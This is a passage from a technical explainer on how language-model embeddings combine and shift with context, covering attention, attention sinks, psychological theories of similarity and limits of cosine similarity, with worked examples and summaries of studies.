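A better test compares the same network before and after training. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) did this with sentences in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They used 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, labeled with concepts such as "location", "theater name" and "genre", and averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts. They then left out one combination, fitted a vector to each concept using the other 89, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its concepts. As a baseline, they repeated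 the procedure with shuffled labels. This is a looser kind of additivity than Nagar and colleagues tested, because the parts are fitted concepts rather than words.

For BERT, the results at different stages of training were:

| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine with shuffled labels | Correct combination among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 55% |
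| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 55% |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 48% |

The untrained network has a nearly perfect cosine, but so do the shuffled labels. A clear gap appears by 20,000 steps, and Guo and colleagues conclude that additivity emerges from training. The last column complicates this. The untrained network already finds the right combination 44% of the time, compared with 4% for shuffled labels, and training hardly improves on that. (With only 90 combinations, the margin of error is about 10 points either way.)

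An untrained network can do this because sentences about the same concepts share words, and therefore share the same random token vectors. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) similarly proves that if a document's vector is the average of its words' vectors, its expected value is a weighted sum of topic vectors, even if the word vectors are random. So Nagar and colleagues may be partly right, because an architecture can produce additivity by itself. But it takes training to place "zoo" nearer to "aquarium" than to "dough".

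Guo and colleagues also compared the layers of SBERT, a small sentence-embedding model. Since the baseline differs between layers, they divided the gap by the largest gap possible:

(real cosine − shuffled cosine) / (1 − shuffled cosine)

This score rose from 0.49 at the input to 0.66 at layer 5, then fell to 0.56 at layer 6, the final layer. The paper suggests that the final layer specializes in the model's training task. The raw cosine exaggerates the decline. It fell from 0.94 to 0.78 between the last two layers, but the shuffled cosine fell further, from 0.83 to 0.49.

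### Longer texts

The evidence on longer texts conflicts. *Reading a Legal Question Word by Word* (2026) examined 922 Vietnamese headlines that each contained two questions. A weighted sum of the two questions' vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 with the vector of the whole headline, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 for the opening question alone. The weights were about 0.65 for the opening question and 0.40 to 0.50 for the second.

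*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tried to rebuild the embeddings of 48 sentences from the embeddings of the separate claims each sentence makes. The best weighted sum left a residual of 0.94 with one model and 0.9999 with Qwen3, where 1 would mean it explained nothing. The headline study also used Qwen3 models, so the choice of model doesn't obviously explain why the two studies' results differ. A residual of 0.9999 would put a sentence's embedding almost at right angles to those of all its claims, which is hard to believe when the model was built to match texts by meaning.

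### Where sums fail

"A white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box" contain the same words, so a sum with a fixed weight for each word gives both the same vector. *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (2013) makes this objection with "John drank wine" and "wine drank John". Weighting words by position would give the two box prompts different vectors, but the sum still wouldn't record which box is white.

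Contextual embeddings change with word order. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026), scrambling all the words in a text lowered its cosine with the original to 0.73 for T5's contextual embeddings, compared with around 0.90 for the average of T5's token embeddings. The difference comes from attention, whose weights change with the text. This result doesn't show whether an image generator uses the information about word order.

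Idioms and opaque compounds cause a different problem. A ladybird is a beetle, and neither "lady" nor "bird" suggests one. If addition fails for such compounds, sums should fit best when people can easily predict a compound's meaning from its parts. Nagar and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 for Google's model, 0.23 for OpenAI's, 0.22 for Mistral's and −0.11 for BERT. Even 0.28 accounts for only 8% of the variation, so the positive correlations are too weak to prove their claim that the models behave consistently with human judgments. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) also found that phrase vectors were fairly predictable from their parts, but that this predictability generally didn't match human judgments of compositionality. A model's vector for an opaque compound may therefore stay close to the sum of its word vectors.

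Adjectives such as "fake" are difficult for a weighted sum because they can cancel part of the noun's meaning. A fake gun, unlike a red one, arguably isn't a gun, but "fake" + "gun" still contains the whole vector for "gun". The effect also varies with the noun. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) reports that a language model judged that a "fake leg" is probably not a leg, but that a "counterfeit attack" on a shopping website is definitely an attack, apparently because it took the phrase to mean an attack involving counterfeits. A sum adds the same vector for "counterfeit" whatever the noun. One alternative treats the adjective as a function that transforms the noun's vector. Boleda, Baroni and colleagues, in *Intensionality was only alleged*, found that models of this kind did better than pooling or intersecting the features of the two words.

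Negation should reverse the effect of a word, but adding a vector for "no" leaves the word's own vector in place. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested this in CLIP by ranking photographs by their similarity to "a X" and to "no X" for many kinds of object. The two rankings were almost the same (correlation 0.94). For "no X", a photograph without the object outranked one with it only 11% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Phrases that named two objects, even "neither A nor B", gave them nearly equal weight.

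Putting "not" before an object's name shifted CLIP's vector by 31% of its length, so CLIP doesn't ignore the word altogether. The shifts had similar directions for different objects (their mean cosine was 0.62), so "not" itself behaves much like one more term in a sum. When Alshehri and colleagues amplified the part of the vector that the object's name couldn't account for, the success rate rose to about 66%. At its normal strength, that part is too weak to outweigh the object's name.

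## How does context change a word's vector?

The word "bank" has one token embedding for all its senses. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes a model of language in which this embedding is roughly an average of separate vectors for the different senses, weighted by how common each sense is. If nine out of ten uses of "bank" in the training text are financial, the embedding mostly reflects finance, even when the word appears in a sentence about a river.

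A transformer starts with this vector and adjusts it through attention, which is called self-attention when it updates each token's vector using the vectors of tokens in the same text.

### Self-attention, step by step

Take a token i whose current vector is xᵢ. The layer multiplies xᵢ by three matrices, which the model learned in training, to get three new vectors:

- The query, qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, helps determine which tokens i draws on.
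- The key, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, helps determine which tokens draw on i.
- The value, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ, is what those tokens receive.

To update token i, the layer then does the following:

1. It scores every token j by comparing i's query with j's key: sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in a key.
2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function: αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
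3. It adds the weighted sum of the values to the token's running vector: xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Suppose vectors have only two dimensions, one for water and one for money, and "bank" starts in between, at (1, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, let the three matrices leave every vector unchanged. In "the river bank", the update to "bank" uses these numbers:

| | "the" | "river" | "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
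| Vector | (0.2, 0.2) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Dot product with "bank" | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Score (divided by √2) | 0.28 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Weight | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The weighted sum is 0.14 × (0.2, 0.2) + 0.43 × (2, 0) + 0.43 × (1, 1) = (1.32, 0.46). Adding it moves "bank" from (1, 1) to (2.32, 1.46), towards water. If we replace "river" with "loan", at (0, 2), "bank" moves to (1.46, 2.32) instead. The two "bank" vectors started out identical and now have a cosine similarity of 0.90.

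The matrices are the same for every text, but the weights depend on the words in it. In "the river loan", the update to "loan" would give "river" a weight of only 0.05, because their vectors are at right angles. By contrast, the weighted sums that Nagar and colleagues fitted gave the first word of every compound the same weight.

### Heads, layers and position

Each layer has several sets of these matrices, called attention heads, which work in parallel. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that link an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. In the smallest model, one head put an average of 76% of the noun's attention weight on the adjective.

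That head is cruder than it looked, because it seems mainly to link each token to the one before it. In phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", it put most of the weight on "of". It still matters for meaning. Rivière and Trott compared the model's vectors with people's ratings of how related two uses of a word are. Disabling this head, a neighbouring one, or both reduced the fit more than disabling other heads in the same layer, by about a fifth of the original fit. A larger Pythia model had heads that put weight on the adjective even when "sort of" came in between, but disabling six of them made almost no difference, probably because other heads do the same thing.

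After attention, a small neural network called a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately and adds its output to that vector. The block can respond to combinations of features, so once attention has shifted the vector for "bank" towards the riverside meaning, the block might add features such as mud or grass.

The next layer repeats the process on the updated vectors, so information can travel indirectly. In "the muddy river bank", the vector for "river" can take in information from "muddy" in one layer, and the vector for "bank" can then get that information from "river" in the next.

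Attention does not depend on word order unless the model adds position information to the token vectors or includes it in the attention scores. Without that information, an encoder that processes the whole text at once would give "white" the same vector in "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box".

Some evidence suggests that different layers do different work. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) found that in the early layers of five models, vectors that point in a similar direction to those of function words such as "the" and "was" tend to be short. Replacing such tokens' vectors with zeros in BERT's early layers cut its accuracy at labelling parts of speech from 91% to below 10%, but did little harm to tasks that depend on meaning. Removing influential tokens from late layers had the opposite effect. This fits an old theory that early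 layers handle grammar and later ones meaning. But the model also had to label the tokens whose vectors had been erased, so a large drop in the grammar task is not very surprising.

### Reading in one direction or both

In an encoder such as T5, every token can draw on every other token. Most language models only let a token draw on itself and the tokens before it, so the sums in steps 2 and 3 run over j ≤ i. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents a model that has to predict the next token from drawing on that token. Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu point out in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* that CLIP's text encoder has the same restriction.

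In such a model, a later word therefore can't affect the vector for an earlier one. CLIP computes the same vector for "nurse" in "a photo of a nurse" and "a photo of a nurse shark". Only the vectors for "shark" and the end marker can reflect that this is a fish. Similarly, "bearded" changes the vector for "nurse" in "a bearded nurse", but "with a beard" doesn't change it in "a nurse with a beard". CLIP still encodes the beard in the second prompt, in the vectors for "beard" and the end marker. T5 can also encode it in the vector for "nurse".

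Left-to-right models can't use later words when they compute a word's vector, so researchers have to design their tests around this limit. Rivière and Trott left out ambiguous verbs because the words that settle a verb's meaning come after it, as in "broke the promise". Liu and colleagues fed each text to the left-to-right models twice in a row and measured only the second copy, where every token can draw on the whole of the first.

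### How far does the vector move?

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared word vectors in BERT, GPT-2 and an older model called ELMo. For each word, it took the average cosine between the word's vectors in different sentences and subtracted the average cosine between random words. The subtraction was necessary because even random words had a cosine of almost 1 in GPT-2's last layer. This adjusted similarity fell from layer to layer in all three models, which means that a word's vectors became more specific to their sentences. Words like "the", "of" and "to" varied the most even though they are hardly ambiguous, so appearing in varied contexts evidently changes a word's vector even when its meaning stays the same.

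Ethayarajh's best-known finding is that a single fixed vector explains, on average, less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors, but this is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. According to its formula, the measure is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the best single direction. For vectors of equal length, that share can't be smaller than their average cosine. Random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 had an average cosine of about 0.6, and vectors of the same word should be at least that similar, yet the share for a single word was only about 30% before any subtraction. The results would be consistent if the calculation counted only variation around each word's average vector. In that case, the 5% figure wouldn't show how much of the word's vector is the average itself.

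In a current model, context seems mostly to move a word's vector around within that word's own region of the space, at least until the last few layers. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) gave Qwen3-8B passages from Wikipedia that ended in a noun and compared the nouns' vectors. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a noun's nearest neighbours were the same noun in other passages. The share fell in later layers, to between 20% and 40% for the most varied sets of nouns, which is still hundreds of times what chance would give.

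Ambiguous words should move further. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two uses of the same word, such as "grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear". They also measured it for words that keep their meaning while the sentence is reordered, such as "cat" in "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat":

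| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, two meanings (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, two meanings (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, two meanings (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentence (median) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Scott and colleagues conclude that the larger distances reflect meaning, since word order alone can't account for them. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the sentences that use a word in two senses contain different ones. A fairer comparison would use the word with the same meaning in two unrelated sentences. Some of their pairs can't test meaning, such as "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". All three models process text from left to right, so neither vector for "bank" can be affected by "river" or "money", which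 come later. Any distance between the two vectors comes from "The" and "I need to go to the".

The distances shrink in the late layers, but the difference in meaning remains. Scott and colleagues took the ambiguous word's vector from one sentence and inserted it into the other. In late layers, on average at least 93% of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those for the sentence the vector came from, compared with 23% to 41% in early layers. A swap near the final layer is almost certain to have this effect, because the model computes its prediction directly from the last vector. Still, the result shows that two vectors can have a fairly high cosine and lead to very different predictions. The late layers are probably turning a description of the current word into a prediction of the next one, which would also explain why Osman and colleagues found fewer neighbours of the same word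 in those layers. Text encoders such as CLIP's are trained on a different task, so they may not behave the same way.

### Separate senses or a continuum?

Ethayarajh argued that a word's vectors don't form a few tight clusters, one for each sense a dictionary might list for a word like "lamb", because even words with very few senses have vectors that vary so much. The human data also look more like a continuum. In Rivière and Trott's data, people rated the relatedness of two uses of a word on a scale from 1 to 5. Cosine distances in the best Pythia model accounted for 60% of the variation in those ratings, compared with a benchmark of 64% for human agreement.

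In *CALE*, Liétard and Loiseau (2025) tested for clusters more directly and also tried to create them. They used a body of text in which experts had labelled words with concepts from WordNet, a large database of word meanings. For example, "recognize" expresses the same concept as "distinguish" in "recognize forms and shapes", but a different one in "recognize their autonomy". They trained existing models on about 156,000 pairs of words in context, moving the two words' vectors closer together if they expressed the same concept and further apart if they didn't.

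For a model called XLM-R, this reversed the order of the average distances:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, different concepts | 0.130 | 0.343 |
| Different words, same concept | 0.157 | 0.269 |

Before training, sharing a word brought two vectors closer than sharing a concept did, which matches the neighbours in Qwen3-8B. After training, sharing a concept had the larger effect.

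The improvement in telling senses apart was modest. On pairs with the same word, accuracy rose from about 60% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best of the retrained models reached 67%. Liétard and Loiseau measured clustering with the silhouette score. If a is a vector's average distance from others with the same concept and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, the score is

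(b − a) / max(a, b)

It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. The original XLM-R scored −0.06 at best, and no retrained model scored above 0.05.

This is partly because WordNet splits meanings so finely that even people would struggle to tell some of them apart. The score also pools thousands of concepts, so the two main senses of "bank" could still be clearly separated. But for the many words with related senses, the evidence suggests that the regions for those senses blend into one another.

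### Attention sinks

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no other word is relevant. Many models add a special start token before the text, and heads often give it most of their weight. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the start token. In CLIP's text encoder, Kim and colleagues found that the start token received about 20 times as much weight as any other token on average. When CLIP updates "nurse" in "a photo of a nurse", it can draw on the start token and five words, so a ratio of 20 would give the start token 20/25, or 80%, of the weight.

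With a causal mask, the start token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every prompt. Its value vector also tends to be short, so a head that puts most of its weight on the start token changes a word's vector very little. If a start token with a value of zero took 80% of the weight in the "river bank" example, the update to "bank" would shrink to a fifth of its size. The two "bank" vectors would then have a cosine of 0.99 instead of 0.90.

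Attention sinks can be useful. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its attention on the start token, which effectively switches the head off. They also argue that sinks keep tokens from blending together over many layers. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start token.

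*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In one, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. A single softmax layer can do this almost perfectly only if it puts nearly all its weight on the start token wherever there is no trigger. It can't instead give ordinary tokens values close to zero, because it would then have nothing to average when the trigger appears. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at some position. Attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 can do the task without a sink.

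*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disputes that softmax is the cause. It traces sinks to a particular layer, where the first token's vector becomes huge and points in almost the same direction for every input. That may well be how sinks form, but changing the softmax also has a large effect. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, mentions a version of softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than 1. This change cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%.

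Sinks may keep useful context out of the prompt vectors that an image generator uses. Kim and colleagues found that for prompts like "a black car and a white clock", CLIP's attention weights reflected which words belong together, such as "white" and "clock". But in the final vectors, words that belong together were no more similar than words that don't. They suggest the sink is responsible, because a head that puts nearly all its weight on the start token adds nearly the same vector to every word.

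However, the similarity test may be too strict. The vector for "clock" could encode that the clock is white without becoming more similar to the vector for "white", since the value matrix can write that information in another direction. Kim and colleagues also found the same mismatch in T5, whose input has no start token, so a sink on the start token can't fully explain it.

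## Why does the similarity of two concepts depend on context?

Someone thinking about fruit would pick "android" as the odd one out of "apple", "orange" and "android". Someone thinking about phones would pick "orange", because the other two bring rival operating systems to mind. Both answers are valid, but a fixed table of word vectors has only one cosine similarity for each pair, so the odd one out stays the same whatever the person has in mind.

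Psychologists debated this question long before language models existed. Many represented concepts as points in a space and measured how dissimilar two concepts were by the distance between their points.

### Tversky's case against distances

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that human judgments of similarity break rules that any distance must obey. One rule is symmetry, which means that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. But 66 of 69 students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two more groups rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, and one group saw each pair in the opposite order. On average, the ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

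Another rule, the triangle inequality, is that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. So if Jamaica is close to Cuba and Cuba is close to Russia, Jamaica can't be very far from Russia. But Jamaica resembles Cuba because of geography and Cuba resembled Russia because of politics, while Jamaica and Russia have little in common.

Measuring similarity as a single distance also implies that the more similar of two pairs must be the less different one. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another group which pair was more *different*, and 70% chose the two Germanys.

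Tversky's alternative treats each concept as a set of features:

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here f measures how much a set of features matters, A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, and A − B contains those that only a has. If people focus on the subject of a comparison, its distinctive features count for more, so α is larger than β. Suppose someone knows five features of North Korea and ten of China, four of which apply to both, and each feature counts as 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, North Korea's similarity to China is 4 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.3. China's similarity to North Korea is 4 − 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8.

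The importance of a feature can also depend on what else is under consideration. Tversky asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only the third option:

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky's explanation is that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features that define those groups. A simpler explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden and Poland took votes from Hungary. If we add those votes back, Sweden's side gets 49% in the first group and 40% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated this type of experiment and found an average effect of 4.75%. Once they ruled out vote-splitting,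 the effect fell to 0.41%, which was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

Another of Tversky's experiments avoids the problem because the students rated pairs instead of choosing between options. They rated neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland, as more similar in lists that mixed European and American pairs than in lists from a single continent, where sharing a continent doesn't set any pair apart. But the effect was only just statistically significant. The evidence that people's judgments shift with the other items on a list is therefore weaker than its fame suggests. It is much less controversial that their judgments shift when they have a particular basis for comparison in mind, such as fruit or phones.

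### Nosofsky's reweighted distance

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can cope with context if each dimension has a weight that the context can change:

d(i, j) = [ Σₘ wₘ · |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|ʳ ]^(1/r)

Here xᵢₘ is the position of concept i on dimension m, and the weights wₘ add up to 1. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* sets r to 1 for dimensions that people can easily separate and to 2 for those that blend together. It then converts distance to similarity with s = e⁻ᵈ.

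To apply this to the triplet, let the dimensions be fruit and technology, with "apple" at (1, 1), "orange" at (1, 0) and "android" at (0, 1). If someone thinking about fruit gives that dimension a weight of 0.8, the distance between "apple" and "orange" is 0.8 × |1 − 1| + 0.2 × |1 − 0| = 0.2, and their similarity is e⁻⁰·² = 0.82. The similarities for three sets of weights are:

| Weight on fruit | Weight on technology | apple–orange | apple–android | orange–android | Odd one out |
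|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 | android |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.37 | tie |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.37 | orange |

The three points never move. Nosofsky and Johansen accordingly describe similarity as "not an invariant relation but a context-dependent one".

A theory like this could explain almost any judgment if it had enough freedom to choose the weights, so it needs independent evidence. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky worked out the positions of 16 stimuli from how often people confused them. The same positions, with similarities adjusted for attention, accurately predicted how people sorted the stimuli in four other tasks.

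Reweighting also explains the example of Jamaica and Russia. The triangle inequality holds only while the weights stay the same, and people switch from geography to politics halfway through the example. Asymmetry is harder to explain, because any one set of weights gives the same distance from North Korea to China as from China to North Korea. The weights would have to depend on which country comes first. Tversky concedes, though, that symmetry is a useful approximation in many situations.

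### Two ways to bring context into a language model

In a language model, attention uses context to change the vectors themselves. Suppose that a sentence about phones moves "apple" from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5). Even with equal weights, "apple" is now 1 away from "orange" and 0.5 away from "android", so "orange" becomes the odd one out. Nosofsky's method instead keeps the points fixed and changes how we measure the distances between them. Attention can move "apple" this way only if the text mentions phones, not if someone merely has them in mind.

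Researchers can also choose the context themselves, by projecting vectors on a direction. In 2022 Grand and colleagues did this with static word vectors. To order animals by size, they subtracted the vector for "small" from the vector for "big" and measured how far each animal's vector extends in the resulting direction:

score(x) = x · u, where u = (big − small) / |big − small|

The same animals would fall in a different order along a direction for danger. A shark and a dolphin might be close in size but far apart in danger, with no change to either vector. Comparing animals along a single direction is an extreme case of reweighting, in which that direction gets all the weight and everything at right angles to it gets none.

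Projection works best if a feature has roughly the same direction for every concept. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give an example from an image-processing network. They took its vector for a picture of a pink ball, subtracted the vector for a ball and added the vector for an elephant. The result was close to the vector for a pink elephant. Other features are less consistent across concepts. For example, "big" means a very different size for a mouse than for a whale, which is one reason to build a separate size direction for each category.

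### Do the models shift as people do?

In the CoSimLex dataset, people rated the similarity of each word pair in two different passages. "Put" and "give" scored 2.88 in a passage containing "as J.T. put it" and "give them", but 7.83 in one where characters put or give their support to someone. A static embedding table would predict the same similarity in both passages for every pair.

Liétard and Loiseau compared the changes in people's ratings with the changes in XLM-R's cosines for 340 English pairs. The correlation was 0.18 for the model's first four layers, 0.69 for layers 14 to 17 and 0.63 for the last four. Their retrained version reached 0.74, but the improvement could be due to chance. A correlation of 0.69 accounts for about half of the variation, so the model's cosines do reflect context, but often not to the same degree as people's ratings.

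Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed comparison in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave the language model LLaMA3-70B definitions instead of single words, which avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat". The prompt contained example definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defined, and ended with a new definition and an arrow. They represented the new concept with the vector at that final arrow in the model's second-to-last layer.

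On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs with human similarity ratings, the similarities between these vectors had a correlation of 0.776 with the ratings, compared with 0.464 for FastText, a table of static word vectors. The definitions may account for some of the difference, because FastText was given only the word itself.

Xu and colleagues also used a large set of choices in which people had picked the odd one out of three pictures of everyday objects. The model matched 52.4% of the choices, against 43.5% for FastText. Guessing would match 33.3%, and the estimated ceiling is 67.7% because people disagree. The model was therefore a little over halfway from guessing to the ceiling. It did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, which a definition may not mention. The method could also have lowered the score, because each object had the same vector whatever the other two objects were.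 The third object therefore couldn't change the similarity of the first two, as it might for a person.

In their last test, Xu and colleagues combined projection with vectors changed by a prompt, and compared the results with human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as the size of animals. The prompt first included the two extremes, for example an ant and a whale, and then asked the model to rate each of the other animals. Xu and colleagues projected the resulting vectors on the direction from the smallest animal to the largest. The median correlation with the human ratings was 0.817, and the correlation was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations. The weakest result was for the age of clothing. The prompt contained the answers for the two extremes, but the model still did better than static vectors when Xu and colleagues left out the items with extreme values.

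Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, added something close to Nosofsky's weights to models that process images. Their similarity score for images i and j, given a context image c, is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

The vectors xᵢ and xⱼ have length 1, and a small network computes the matrix A_c from the context image. If A_c has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is the ordinary cosine. Unequal numbers on the diagonal would make some dimensions count more than others, as in Nosofsky's formula, and nonzero numbers off the diagonal let the model emphasize directions that combine several dimensions.

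In one example, a model compares pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without a context image, it pairs the two vehicles and makes the dog the odd one out. With a deer as context, it pairs the two pictures that contain animals and makes the canoe the odd one out, as people did. Across six versions of three vision models, using the context image raised accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points over a comparable model without it. The best version reached 68.7%.

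That gain is less surprising given how the study collected its data. People saw eight pictures around a central one and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues then treated each unpicked picture as the odd one out in a group with the two picked ones, although nobody had chosen an odd one out directly. The right answer therefore depends on the central picture, and a model that never receives that picture is at a disadvantage. It would have been useful to know how well a plain cosine between each picture and the central one does on this task.

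### When cosine misleads

Two words can have a high cosine because they are related rather than alike. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares benchmarks built from people's answers to different questions. WordSim353 measures association, so "bank" and "money" score high. In SimLex, only near-synonyms such as "happy" and "glad" score high, and "old" and "new" score low. Cosines from BERT correlated at 0.54 with the WordSim353 ratings but only 0.39 with the SimLex ratings.

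Opposites such as "old" and "new" appear in similar contexts, because almost anything that can be old can be new. The distributional hypothesis therefore predicts similar vectors for the two words, which are alike in most respects but differ in the one that usually matters. Relatedness could also complicate the case of "nurse". A high cosine with "woman" might mean that the model associates the job with women, but it could also come from text in which nurses look after women, such as articles about childbirth. The WEAT compares "woman" with "man", which removes what the two words have in common but can't separate these explanations.

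Cosine is also symmetric, so it can't reproduce Tversky's asymmetries. Zhou and colleagues propose a score that can. They train a classifier to recognize which word a contextual embedding belongs to, and measure similarity by the probability that it mistakes one word for another. The classifier is more likely to mistake "cat" for "animal" than "animal" for "cat". Its scores matched human ratings somewhat better than cosine did, with correlations of 0.67 on WordSim353 and 0.44 on SimLex. Researchers can also set the context by deciding which words the classifier can choose from.

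Word frequency also distorts cosines. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. They counted a BERT cosine above 0.8 as the same meaning, because that cutoff worked best on the training examples. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, the experts had labelled 54% as the same meaning, but only 25% had cosines above the cutoff.

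The effect persisted after the researchers controlled for the number of senses, so it isn't fully explained by the fact that frequent words tend to have more senses. They found that the vectors of a frequent word spread over a larger region, which tends to lower the cosines between them. So in BERT, a low cosine between two common words is weaker evidence of a difference in meaning than the same cosine between two rare words. A simple adjustment for frequency hardly improved the match with human ratings.

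### When rescaling changes the cosines

A more basic objection is that training may not determine the cosines at all. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove this for a simple type of recommendation model. Let X be a table of which viewers watched which films. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ is close to X. Each row of B is a film's vector, each row of XA is a viewer's vector, and their dot product predicts whether the viewer will watch the film. One common way to train the model is to minimize

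‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large values. A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ. Now take any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal, multiply A by D, and multiply B by its inverse:

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

Film and viewer vectors can be rescaled in ways that change the cosine between films without changing any prediction or the penalty. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a viewer has the vector (2, 1). The predicted scores are 3 and 1, and the films' cosine is 0. If we triple the first entry of each film's vector and divide the viewer's first entry by three, the scores stay the same, but the cosine rises to 0.8. Rescaling the second entries in the same way instead gives a cosine of −0.8, and training doesn't favor any of these versions over the others.

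Stretching a dimension is much like giving it a larger weight in Nosofsky's formula, except that context sets his weights, while the stretching here is arbitrary. If the model has as many dimensions as there are films, one choice of D makes the cosine between any two different films zero.

The result depends on the penalty. Another common version penalizes the viewer vectors and the film vectors separately:

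‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Rescaling now changes the penalty, so the cosines have definite values. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those values are the best measure of similarity.

They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but have no proof. The argument does extend to word2vec's training objective, which also depends only on dot products between two sets of vectors. It also extends to one part of many language models. Just before such a model compares its contextual vector with the output vector of every token, it multiplies each entry of the contextual vector by a learned number. Doubling one of those numbers and halving the matching entry in every output vector would change the cosines between output vectors but leave all the model's predictions the same. In earlier layers, the nonlinear steps generally prevent this kind of cancellation.

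But a proof that training *could* produce arbitrary cosines doesn't show that it does. Word2vec's cosines work well in practice, probably because training starts both sets of vectors at a similar scale and updates them by similar rules. The correlations with human ratings would also be hard to explain if the cosines were arbitrary. Steck and colleagues suggest training a model directly on cosine similarity as one of the remedies. OpenAI trained CLIP this way, but only on the cosine between a picture's vector and the single vector that represents a whole caption.

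### What "close" has to specify

"'Nurse' is close to 'woman' in CLIP" is too vague to test. A claim like this needs to specify:

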